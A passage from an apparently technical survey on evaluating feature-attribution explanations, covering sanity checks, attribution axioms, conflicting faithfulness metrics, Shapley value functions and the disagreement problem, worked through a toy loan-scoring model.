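The Shapley attribution for A has shares of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. Its entropy is about 1.08 nats (the unit when the formula uses natural logarithms), close to the maximum of 1.10 for three features, and its sparseness is only 0.08. The removal method assigns the whole attribution to low income, so its entropy is 0 and its sparseness is 0.67, the best possible scores with three features. It gets these scores while leaving out missed payments and the postcode, the two largest influences on A's score. An attribution that assigned everything to a feature the model does not use, such as A's shoe size, would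 score just as well.

Stassin and colleagues found that sparseness and entropy ranked explanation methods in almost the same order, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 1, so reporting both metrics adds little.

Comparing entropy across datasets is also misleading, because its maximum is ln(n), where n is the number of features. In the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, that maximum ranges from 1.39 for the dataset with the fewest features (4) to 7.48 for the one with the most (1,776). They found a correlation of 0.71 between entropy and the number of features. Feature ablation, another name for the removal method, usually gave simpler explanations than LIME or Kernel SHAP. In A's case, the removal method looks simple because it misses two features that can substitute for each other. Entropy alone can't show whether this also happened in the benchmark.

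Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one of two equally faithful explanations. But if a model uses fifty features, an explanation that lists three is a summary, and its reader should know that.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model has to depend on the model. If it would be the same for a completely different model, it contains no information about this one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this requirement into a test for image classifiers:

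1. Compute an attribution map for an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the learned numbers in the layer nearest the output with random ones, and compute the map again.
3. Carry on down through the layers until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Randomisation score = similarity of φ(x) for the trained model and φ(x) for the randomised model

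Lower similarity between the maps is better. Adebayo and colleagues measured it with rank correlations and image-similarity measures. They also randomised one layer at a time, and trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Those networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but could only guess the labels of new images, so their explanations should also have differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

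Replacing 0.6 and 0.2 in the loan model's formula with random numbers is a small version of the test. If the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.5, A's Shapley attributions change from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5. A method that just lists every feature with a value of 1 would give the same explanation before and after, so it would fail the test.

The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, which produces sharp, attractive pictures. These hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed.

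With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, because the method multiplies its result by the input image. But the signs of the attributions changed, and the rank correlation computed with signs fell to about zero almost immediately.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the requirement but questioned the test. One dispute is about the signs of the attributions. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, replied to an early version of the study by printing the sum of the Integrated Gradients attributions beside each map. This sum follows the model score, but rescaling the map for display hides it. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that a person looking at the map wouldn't see such properties anyway. Signs mattered in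 Yeh and colleagues' own check. When they randomised a network's final layer, the Integrated Gradients maps from before and after had a correlation of 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without.

Signs matter even more in random logit, a related Quantus metric that compares the explanations for two different outputs of the same model. The loan model's approval score is 1 minus its denial score, so A's Shapley attributions for approval are −0.3, −0.3 and −0.2. Without the signs, the explanations for approval and denial are identical, so a correct method fails the test.

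Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can determine the test's result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network may respond to it, and its map can resemble the trained network's for a good reason. They revised the test by designing tasks where the right map is known and an untrained network should give a different one. In one task, each input contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient also passed. The revised test is fairer, but it no longer gives a reason to prefer one of these methods over the other, and Yona and Greenfeld suspect that it may be too weak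 to be much use for choosing between methods.

Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers unchanged, at least at first. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that if the lower layers ignore part of an image, the layers above them cannot use it. Similarly, if a lender's software deletes each applicant's name before scoring, the name has no influence even if someone scrambles the scoring formula. A faithful explanation gives the name an importance of 0 before and after the scrambling, which makes the two explanations more alike. In a ResNet, a common type of image network with connections that skip over layers, randomising one layer left much of the output unchanged, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar.

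Binder and colleagues also show that pure noise does very well on the test. Two unrelated random maps have almost no similarity, so an explanation that assigns importance at random appears extremely responsive to the model. Stassin and colleagues confirmed that a random map ranks well. The problem also affects real methods, because gradients in deep networks can be noisy, and some of the plain gradient's good score may come from that noise. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of each image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient. That faithfulness test has its own problems, so it doesn't settle which method is better.

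*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the randomisation check as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. Dependence on the model is indeed necessary, and it is the only property in this section that every explanation needs. But the check's score is imperfect evidence of that dependence, because a good score could come from noise, and a bad one could come from ignoring signs, an unsuitable task or a network that hardly changed. The 2018 study's more lasting result is probably its warning about judging explanations by eye, since a convincing heatmap can come from a network that has learned nothing.

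### Axioms

An axiom is a rule that an attribution method either satisfies or breaks. Completeness, which A's Shapley attributions satisfy, is one example. Sarpong and Commey define several others, including these:

- sensitivity: a feature that changes the score gets an attribution other than 0
- implementation invariance: two models that always give the same output get the same attributions

The sensitivity axiom is unrelated to max-sensitivity. Axioms have an advantage over scores because a proof that a method satisfies an axiom holds for every dataset. Toolkits still check axioms numerically because software often only approximates the method.

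Completeness is easy to write as a formula:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = s(x) − s(baseline)

The removal method's attributions for A add up to 0.2 instead of 0.8, so they violate completeness. Three random numbers rescaled to add up to 0.8 would satisfy it. The required total also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an applicant who has only a low income and scores 0.3, A's attributions should add up to 0.6, with none assigned to low income. An explanation that claims to divide up the whole score must satisfy completeness, but the property is irrelevant to someone who wants to know what changing one feature would do, which is what the removal method measures.

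The plain gradient can violate sensitivity. Suppose a lender's score rises with each missed payment up to three and then stays level. For someone with five missed payments, the gradient is 0, although clearing all five would lower the score. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over the whole path from the baseline. Sensitivity is close to a necessary condition, but it is very weak, since an attribution of 0.001 is enough to satisfy it. It also requires a specified starting point, because missed payments raise the score from the baseline of 0.1, but removing them from A's application does not change the score.

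Implementation invariance requires identical explanations only for models that agree on every possible input, including impossible applicants. Two lenders that score every real applicant identically can therefore get different explanations. For example, the loan formula with max(missed payments, postcode) and the version with missed payments + postcode − missed payments × postcode differ only at values between 0 and 1. No applicant has such values, but the gradient depends on them. For A, the second version has gradients of 0, 0 and 0.2, the same as the removal method's attribution. The first version has a tie inside the maximum, and software that splits the tie evenly gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as the Shapley attribution. The gradient still satisfies the axiom because the two versions disagree on some possible inputs.

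An explanation that ignores the model also satisfies implementation invariance, because it gives any two models the same attributions. The axiom makes sense for explaining a decision to an applicant, who is affected only by the output, but an engineer who wants to know which of two equivalent formulas a program contains needs a method that violates the axiom.

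## Whether faithfulness metrics measure the same thing

### One metric in four programs

Infidelity has one published formula, so every program that computes it should give an explanation the same score. Le and colleagues tested this on one image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the classifier from the paper that introduced the metric. They explained the classifier's output with Integrated Gradients, saliency and GradientShap, which uses gradients to estimate Shapley values. They scored each explanation with the original code, Quantus, Captum and InterpretDL (a toolkit for the PaddlePaddle neural network framework), leaving every setting at its default. Lower scores are better.

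| Program | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

All four programs rank Integrated Gradients first, GradientShap second and saliency last, but the scores and the gaps between them differ widely. Saliency's score is 209 times GradientShap's in Quantus, about six times in the original code, and 5% higher in Captum.

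Le and colleagues attribute this to the programs' default perturbation functions, which determine how each program alters the image. Infidelity squares the error in the total predicted change, so small errors for individual pixels can add up. Suppose an explanation overstates the effect of every pixel by 0.01. If a program changes 10 pixels by one unit each, the total error is 0.1 and the infidelity is 0.01. If it changes 500 pixels, the total error is 5 and the infidelity is 25, which is 2,500 times higher even though the explanation is equally wrong about each pixel.

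The unchanged ranking is only mildly reassuring. The comparison used only one image, and it was easy because the saliency map was visibly noisy and the other two were not. Le and colleagues advise comparing scores only within a toolkit. They consider comparisons between published scores meaningless unless the reader knows which toolkit and settings produced them.

### Reversing the ranking

Changing the settings can change the ranking even within one toolkit, as happened with applicant A's infidelity scores. The table shows the squared errors used to compute those scores.

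| Features removed from A | Shapley | Removal method |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.09 | 0 |
| Postcode | 0.09 | 0 |
| Low income | 0 | 0 |
| **Average for single features** | **0.06** | **0** |
| Missed payments, postcode | 0 | 0.36 |
| Missed payments, low income | 0.09 | 0 |
| Postcode, low income | 0.09 | 0 |
| **Average for pairs** | **0.06** | **0.12** |

The removal method does better than Shapley when the test removes single features and worse when the test removes pairs. If a test mixes the two, which method does better depends on the proportions. Shapley always scores 0.06, while the removal method scores 0.12 times the share of pairs, so they tie when half of the removals are pairs.

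The reversal occurs because the two methods are accurate for different changes. The removal method gives the correct effect of changing one feature, but not of changing missed payments and the postcode together. The Shapley attribution is accurate for that pair but overstates the effect of changing either feature alone. Sampling error can't explain the reversal, because the table covers every feature and every pair. Nor can strange inputs, since an applicant without missed payments or outside the flagged postcode is ordinary.

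Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they rank the same two explanations in opposite orders for at least one model output. Infidelity with single features and infidelity with pairs meet this definition. So do comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which rank low income and missed payments in opposite orders as rationales for A's denial.

They also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each conflict with the other two. Their example is a model with four on/off features that scores 20 when all are on. Switching off only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. The model scores 1 with only features 1 and 2 on, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4. The table compares three attributions, taking the two features with the largest values in each as the rationale. Infidelity is calculated by removing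 one feature at a time.

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each metric. The attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 has a perfect infidelity score because it lists the four individual drops exactly, but it has the worst sufficiency because features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. The model is fairly ordinary, since switching on a feature never lowers its score. The proof shows only that these conflicts are possible, and finding out how common they are requires tests on real models.

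### How often the metrics disagree

Psychologists who use several questionnaires for one trait check whether people who score high on one also score high on the others. In 2020, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for saliency maps. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett's team found that the metrics measure different notions of fidelity (another word for faithfulness).

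Stassin and colleagues compared how six faithfulness metrics ranked their nine real explanation methods and three dummies. They tested two classifiers on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a third on 2,000 very small images from CIFAR10. For each pair of metrics, they calculated Kendall's τ, the share of method pairs that both metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With black pixels as the baseline, no two metrics correlated significantly for all three classifiers.

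Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate (the metric that AI Explainability 360 calls faithfulness) ranked the methods fairly similarly on ImageNet. Their τ was 0.82 for one classifier and 0.73 for the other, so they ordered about 91% and 86% of the method pairs the same way. This agreement did not hold on CIFAR10. With only twelve methods, some real correlations may have been too weak to detect. But twelve were enough to show that two of the complexity metrics ranked the methods almost identically, so the faithfulness metrics clearly agree less than those two do.

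Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran a much larger comparison called LATEC. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. The models classify photographs, medical images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points tracing an object's surface). In total, the comparison covers 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and dataset.

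Some methods ranked near the top on one metric and near the bottom on another. Occlusion, an image version of the removal method, covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls. On images, it ranked 2nd of 17 by faithfulness correlation and 16th by pixel flipping, a kind of deletion curve. A method that uses the attention weights inside a transformer, a common type of neural network, ranked first on three faithfulness metrics and last on sufficiency.

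To find out how typical this was, Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks varied less across metrics than random ranks would. For occlusion and three other methods, the ranks passed this test in about 27% of the image cases, only somewhat above the roughly 10% expected by chance. The 27% also includes stability and complexity metrics, so it doesn't measure agreement among faithfulness metrics alone. Changing the dataset or the type of model made little difference.

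For Kernel SHAP and two other methods, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. One reason may be that Kernel SHAP did badly on images, where it ranked 15th or lower on seven of the eleven faithfulness metrics. The metrics are probably more useful for identifying a method that does badly on a type of data than for choosing between several decent ones.

Metrics can also agree on the best method. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared 15 methods for explaining image classifiers on nine metrics of faithfulness, localisation and sensitivity to the predicted class. Their own method, which averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines of random noise, came first on seven metrics and second on the other two. The metrics may still have ranked the other 14 methods differently.

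Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics, ranking the methods separately on each, and reporting the average rank together with its spread. The spread is valuable because it shows where the metrics conflict. The average is harder to interpret because it depends on how many metrics test each property. If six metrics test whether the output depends on the highlighted features and two test whether those features are enough by themselves, the average mostly reflects dependence.

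Some agreement between a method and a metric is also circular. In a study of 32 tabular datasets, Pereira and colleagues found that feature ablation (the removal method) often scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on the faithfulness estimate metric. The metric almost repeats the calculation that produced the attributions, which is also why the removal method gets +1 for applicant A.

Pereira and colleagues also used selectivity, another kind of deletion curve, which they consider useful for comparing feature ablation fairly with the other methods. They divided their results into ten bands according to the models' F1 scores. For inputs that every model classified correctly, Kernel SHAP had a better average faithfulness estimate than LIME in all ten bands, but LIME had better average selectivity in eight of them. LIME's lead on selectivity was never more than 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Selectivity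 hardly distinguished between the methods, and a table showing only their ranks would hide this.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show that people can choose evaluation settings to favour an explanation they prefer.

### Whether a metric agrees with itself

Two metrics may disagree because they measure different things or because at least one of them is noisy. Comparing them with each other can't separate these causes, so it helps to check whether each metric gives consistent results on its own. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built a tool called MetaQuantus to do this. It works as follows:

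1. Add a little noise to the input or to the model's learned numbers, keeping the predicted class the same. The metric's scores and its ranking of explanation methods should barely change.
2. Add enough noise to change the predicted class. The scores should now change, and they should get worse.
3. Average the results for scores and rankings under both kinds of noise, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Higher is better.

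Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on ImageNet, two from each of five categories. Among the faithfulness metrics, pixel flipping scored 0.70 and faithfulness correlation scored 0.48, the lowest of the ten.

The ranking results are more worrying than the overall scores. The ImageNet test compared three explanation methods and counted how often each method kept its rank after a little noise was added. Shuffling three methods at random would leave a third of the ranks unchanged on average. With faithfulness correlation, 34% of ranks stayed the same with noise in the input and 33% with noise in the model, so its rankings for individual images were no more repeatable than a random shuffle. Pixel flipping did much better, at 71% and 72%. For each of the eight metrics from other categories, at least 75% of ranks stayed the same.

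Hedström and colleagues suggest that faithfulness metrics do badly here because they are very sensitive to their settings. Random sampling may also contribute, because faithfulness correlation tests random subsets of pixels, which can differ between two runs on the same image. A larger sample would reduce that problem. Averages over many images may also be steadier than the rankings for single images, but someone explaining a decision about one person's scan or loan needs a reliable result for that case.

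A good MetaQuantus score does not show that a metric measures faithfulness. For example, the model's confidence in its original prediction contains no information about the explanation, but it would score very well if used as a metric, because a little noise would hardly affect it and enough noise to change the prediction would lower it. Hedström and colleagues say that without known correct explanations, they can test whether a metric is reliable but not whether it is valid, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability also does not show that people make better decisions with high-scoring explanations.

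### The faithfulness functional

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to see exactly where metrics differ. They write a whole family of metrics as a single formula, which they call the faithfulness functional:

Faithfulness of e = A[ℓ(ω)], for comparisons ω drawn from ν

e is the explanation, and the formula has three parts that the designer of a metric must choose:

- **Comparisons (ν):** which altered inputs to compare with the original, and how often to use each one
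- **Assessment rule (ℓ):** what counts as a good result for the explanation in each comparison
- **Aggregation (A):** how to combine the results into one number, usually by averaging them

They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form, reversing the sign where necessary so that a higher score is always better. The table shows six of them.

| Metric | Altered input | Good result | Aggregation |
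|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input with a chosen change | The attribution predicts the change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Input without a random subset of features | Subsets with larger attributions cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the rationale | The score falls a lot | None needed (one comparison) |
| PGI | Input with noise on the top features | The score changes a lot in either direction | Average |
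| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high | None needed (one comparison) |
| PGU | Input with noise on the other features | The score barely changes | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues sort the metrics into three groups by what they test. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether the attributions correspond to actual changes in the score. Comprehensiveness and PGI test whether the output depends on the features in the explanation. Sufficiency and PGU test whether those features are enough to maintain the output when the others are missing or changed.

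The formula needs restrictions, because otherwise someone could put an entire metric inside one of the three parts. The choice of comparisons can use the explanation but can't involve extra runs of the model. The assessment rule can use only the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. A better result on one comparison must never lower the total (except with correlations, which combine pairs of numbers). The explanation must also affect either the comparisons or the assessment rule, which excludes the fake metric that reports the model's confidence.

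The rewritten version of a metric must also rank every pair of explanations in the same order as the original. The functional gives no score until someone fills in its three parts, and then it gives the same rankings as the metric they have described, so it is not another competing metric.

For applicant A, infidelity reverses the ranking because one test removes single features and the other removes pairs. Both tests use squared error as the assessment rule and the average as the aggregation. The choice of test determines whether the Shapley attribution or the removal method's attribution scores as more faithful, even though it can look like a minor software setting.

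### One requirement or several

Faithfulness metrics might disagree for any of three reasons. Their designers may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share an idea that leaves some details open, or they may want to measure exactly the same quantity but make different errors in measuring it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics share one incompletely specified idea, that an explanation is faithful if its claims about the model's behaviour are true. This leaves open what the explanation claims, which altered inputs the claim covers, and how strictly it must hold.

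Their best argument is that nobody can judge the accuracy of an explanation without knowing what it is meant to claim, which an attribution alone doesn't specify. For example, A's missed payments have a Shapley value of 0.3. That value is correct if it means that missed payments raise the score by 0.3 on average over all the orders in which A's features could be added, but wrong if it means that removing the missed payments would lower A's score by 0.3, because the score would stay at 0.9. A better metric can't determine which meaning is intended, because that depends on what the person giving the explanation is using the number to say.

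This view can be reconciled with the finding by Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues. If dependence and sufficiency are different claims, metrics that test them measure different things, even though they all test whether a claim about the model is accurate. The disagreement is about how to interpret a low correlation between metrics. Someone who thinks the metrics share one target will treat it as a sign of error, while Shanklin and colleagues would expect it even from metrics that work perfectly.

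Some researchers are more pessimistic. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study in which Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover judged some faithfulness metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, who doubt that faithfulness is a sensible goal in some settings for graph neural networks, which process data about connected items such as the atoms in a molecule.

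The evidence supports part of each view. The loan model has no noise and no unrealistic inputs, but infidelity still reverses its ranking. Better measurement can't fix that, so at least some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the metrics test. But faithfulness correlation also reshuffles its own ranking after a tiny change to an image, even though the comparisons, assessment rule and aggregation stay the same. An incomplete definition doesn't explain that instability, so choosing the right claim to test is necessary but not enough to make a noisy metric usable.

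The argument for a single shared idea is also limited because the restrictions on the functional partly build in its conclusion. They admit only metrics that compare the model's scores for different inputs, so these metrics naturally all treat the model's behaviour as the standard. ROAR doesn't fit because it trains new models. An engineer might also have a rival idea of faithfulness, that an explanation is faithful only if it describes the model's internal computation. No choice of comparisons would satisfy that engineer. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such ideas are possible and limit their conclusion to behavioural metrics for attributions and rationales.

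The term "incompletely specified" could also become an excuse for any metric, since a developer with a bad score can always say that the explanation was making some other claim. Shanklin and colleagues answer that the choices need reasons, which can come from the explanation's form, the rules that apply to it and its purpose. Their worked example is the notices that American lenders send to applicants they reject. Requiring reasons lets others challenge the choice of metric, although the reasons may support more than one.

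If the explanation is supposed to help applicant A get a loan, the test must include removing missed payments and the postcode together, because A can't get the loan without changing both. This rules out a test that removes only one feature at a time, which would give a perfect score to an attribution that names only low income.

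## Why sound methods can explain one decision differently

For Applicant A, the Shapley method assigns 0.3 to missed payments, 0.3 to postcode and 0.2 to low income, while the removal method assigns them 0, 0 and 0.2. An auditor who asks what raised A's score from the baseline to 0.9 needs the Shapley values, and someone who asks what changing a single feature would do needs the removal values. Neither set contains an error, so more careful computation would not bring them closer together.

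But readers can't tell from three numbers alone which question they answer. The question depends on settings that explanation software often chooses by default, such as the baseline, the neighbourhood of altered inputs, and the value function, which is the rule for calculating a score when some features are missing.

### The baseline

A's Shapley values so far compare A with someone who has none of the three features. Suppose the comparison is instead with a neighbour who has the same flagged postcode but no missed payments and a decent income. The neighbour scores 0.7, so only 0.2 is left to explain. Missed payments get 0 because the postcode already adds the 0.6, whatever order the features are added in. The postcode gets 0 because A and the neighbour share it, and low income gets 0.2. The Shapley attribution is now 0, 0 and 0.2, the same as the removal method's, although the model, the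 applicant and the method have not changed.

Kavak and Wachinger separate the choice of baseline from the choice of path, the route a method such as Integrated Gradients takes from the baseline to the input. A different baseline changes the total that the attributions must add up to, whereas a different path keeps that total and can only move credit between features that interact. The loan model shows the same pattern when features are added in different orders. Low income always gets 0.2, while the 0.6 moves between missed payments and the postcode.

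Some recent methods use image generators to construct curved paths. When Kavak and Wachinger replaced these with straight lines between the same endpoints, the attributions scored as well or better. The baseline is therefore probably more important to check than the path, at least for image classifiers. With the usual all-black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to a black pixel, even if it is part of the object the classifier recognised.

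### The neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods do the same job in different places. Each fits a simple model g, usually a linear one, to the complicated model f:

Explanation = the g with the smallest average error ℓ(f, g) over altered inputs drawn from a neighbourhood Z

The methods differ in Z and in whether ℓ compares scores or gradients. The table shows seven of them. Gradient × input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value.

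| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Copies with random sets of features switched off, weighted differently by each method | Score |
| Occlusion | Copies that single out one feature at a time | Score |
| Saliency, SmoothGrad | Copies with added noise, vanishingly small for saliency | Gradient |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Copies scaled down towards zero, only very slightly for gradient × input | Gradient |

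Han and colleagues then prove that no explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood, unless the model is as simple as the explanation. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least d. To prove this, they find an input where the explanation's error is at least d and choose a neighbourhood that contains it.

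For the loan model, d is 0.15, meaning that every linear formula misses the score by at least 0.15 for at least one of the eight possible kinds of applicant. The removal method's attribution corresponds to the formula 0.7 + 0.2 × low income. This formula gives the exact score for A and for A with any one feature removed, but it is 0.6 too high for an applicant with no missed payments and an ordinary postcode. If the lender simply added the features up, d would be 0 and one linear formula would give the exact score for every applicant.

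Han and colleagues also tested a neural network that predicts life expectancy from data about countries. They altered the features that each explanation ranked as unimportant, which should barely change the prediction. When they set these features to zero, the methods that switch off or scale down features did best. When they added noise instead, saliency and SmoothGrad did best.

### The value function

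Shapley values need a score for every subset of features, including subsets where the other features are missing. The value function v(S) supplies it, where S is the set of known features. There are two common versions:

Interventional: v(S) = average of s(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from all applicants

Conditional: v(S) = average of s(X) over applicants who have the same values as x for the features in S

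The interventional version keeps the applicant's known features and fills in the rest from random applicants, whether or not the combination makes sense. The conditional version fills in the rest only from people whose known features resemble the applicant's. If the features are independent, the two versions give the same result.

Suppose a second lender ignores the postcode and uses the formula 0.1 + 0.6 × missed payments. Of its 100 applicants, 40 have missed payments and live in a flagged postcode, 40 have neither, 10 have only missed payments, and 10 have only the postcode. The table shows explanations of the score for an applicant with both.

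| Quantity | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| v(missed payments) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| v(postcode) | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| v(both) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **Attribution for missed payments** | **0.30** | **0.21** |
| **Attribution for postcode** | **0** | **0.09** |

The difference comes from v(postcode). Of the 50 people in the flagged postcode, 40 have missed payments, so learning that someone lives there raises their expected score from 0.40 to 0.58. The conditional version credits the postcode for this information, although the lender's formula never uses the postcode. If postcode and missed payments were perfectly correlated, each would get 0.15.

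Researchers disagree about which version is correct. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the interventional version captures what it means to drop a feature from a model. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports the opposite view, that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, say that it depends on the application, and the second lender supports this. Moving house would not change an applicant's score, so 0 is the useful number for someone who wants a loan. A researcher studying who gets turned down would find 0.09 more useful, because it reflects the fact that the lender denies 80% of people in the flagged postcode and 20% of everyone else.

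Each version also has a practical drawback, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). The conditional version requires an additional model of how the features are related, and the interventional version runs the lender's model on inputs unlike the data it was trained on. Someone can build a model so that common explanation methods fail to reveal a feature it uses.

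A number labelled "SHAP" may come from the conditional or the interventional version of the method. The original definition was conditional, but most software computes the interventional version because it is easier. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. A reader who sees "SHAP value for postcode: 0" needs to know which version was used before concluding anything about the lender.

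### How often explanations disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against denial. Twenty-four said that attribution values are not comparable between methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

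Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Four are the top-k comparisons that OpenXAI makes against a known answer (same features, same order, same sign, or both order and sign), applied here to two explanations. The fifth is a rank correlation over chosen features. The sixth is:

Pairwise rank agreement = pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order / all pairs

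A's two attributions both rank missed payments and the postcode equally, but one ranks low income above them and the other ranks it below, so they agree on one of the three pairs of features.

They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, saliency, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets:

- COMPAS: 4,937 criminal defendants, seven features
- German Credit: 1,000 loan applicants, twenty features
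- AG News: 127,600 sentences from news articles
- ImageNet: the classifier's training data, with test photographs from another collection, PASCAL VOC

For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Agreement was generally lower on German Credit. On news sentences, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored segments of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

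On the tabular data, saliency consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Each pair shares a row in the table of neighbourhoods, which is good evidence that much of the disagreement comes from the methods' definitions. Sampling noise probably explains little of it, since Krishna and colleagues used large samples. They suspect, however, that complex models are harder to approximate, and that several methods can therefore be wrong in different ways.

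To find out how people resolve these conflicts, Krishna and colleagues ran a separate online study with 25 participants from universities and companies. When two explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option and gradient × input 7% of the time it was. Common reasons were that a method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%) and that its explanation matched the participant's intuition (32%).

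Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on a personal rule, such as choosing a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested using a metric such as fidelity. The sample is tiny, but none of the personal rules involved asking what the explanation was for.

Another response is to remove the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by adding agreement between explanation methods to a model's training objective. Users then face fewer conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are true. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input to 116 features inside GPT-2 Small, an old language model. The methods'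 importance rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. When the researchers changed each feature and measured the effect on the model's output, the rankings correlated with the size of the effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The methods did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. The set-up may explain part of this gap, because the attributions explained a small classifier trained on the features, while the interventions changed the language model itself.

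### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask how much an attribution tells its reader about the model's behaviour near an input. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Complete: the attributions add up to s(x) minus the average score over the baseline inputs.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

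Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but have not proved one.

The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that some of the baseline inputs lie outside the range the user is asking about. The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

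Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input, such as a score that rises with the feature or one that falls. Specificity is the lowest chance of being right across all models with one behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the other behaviour. (This sensitivity has nothing to do with the axiom or with max-sensitivity.) The theorem states that:

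Specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution comes with a better guarantee than guessing.

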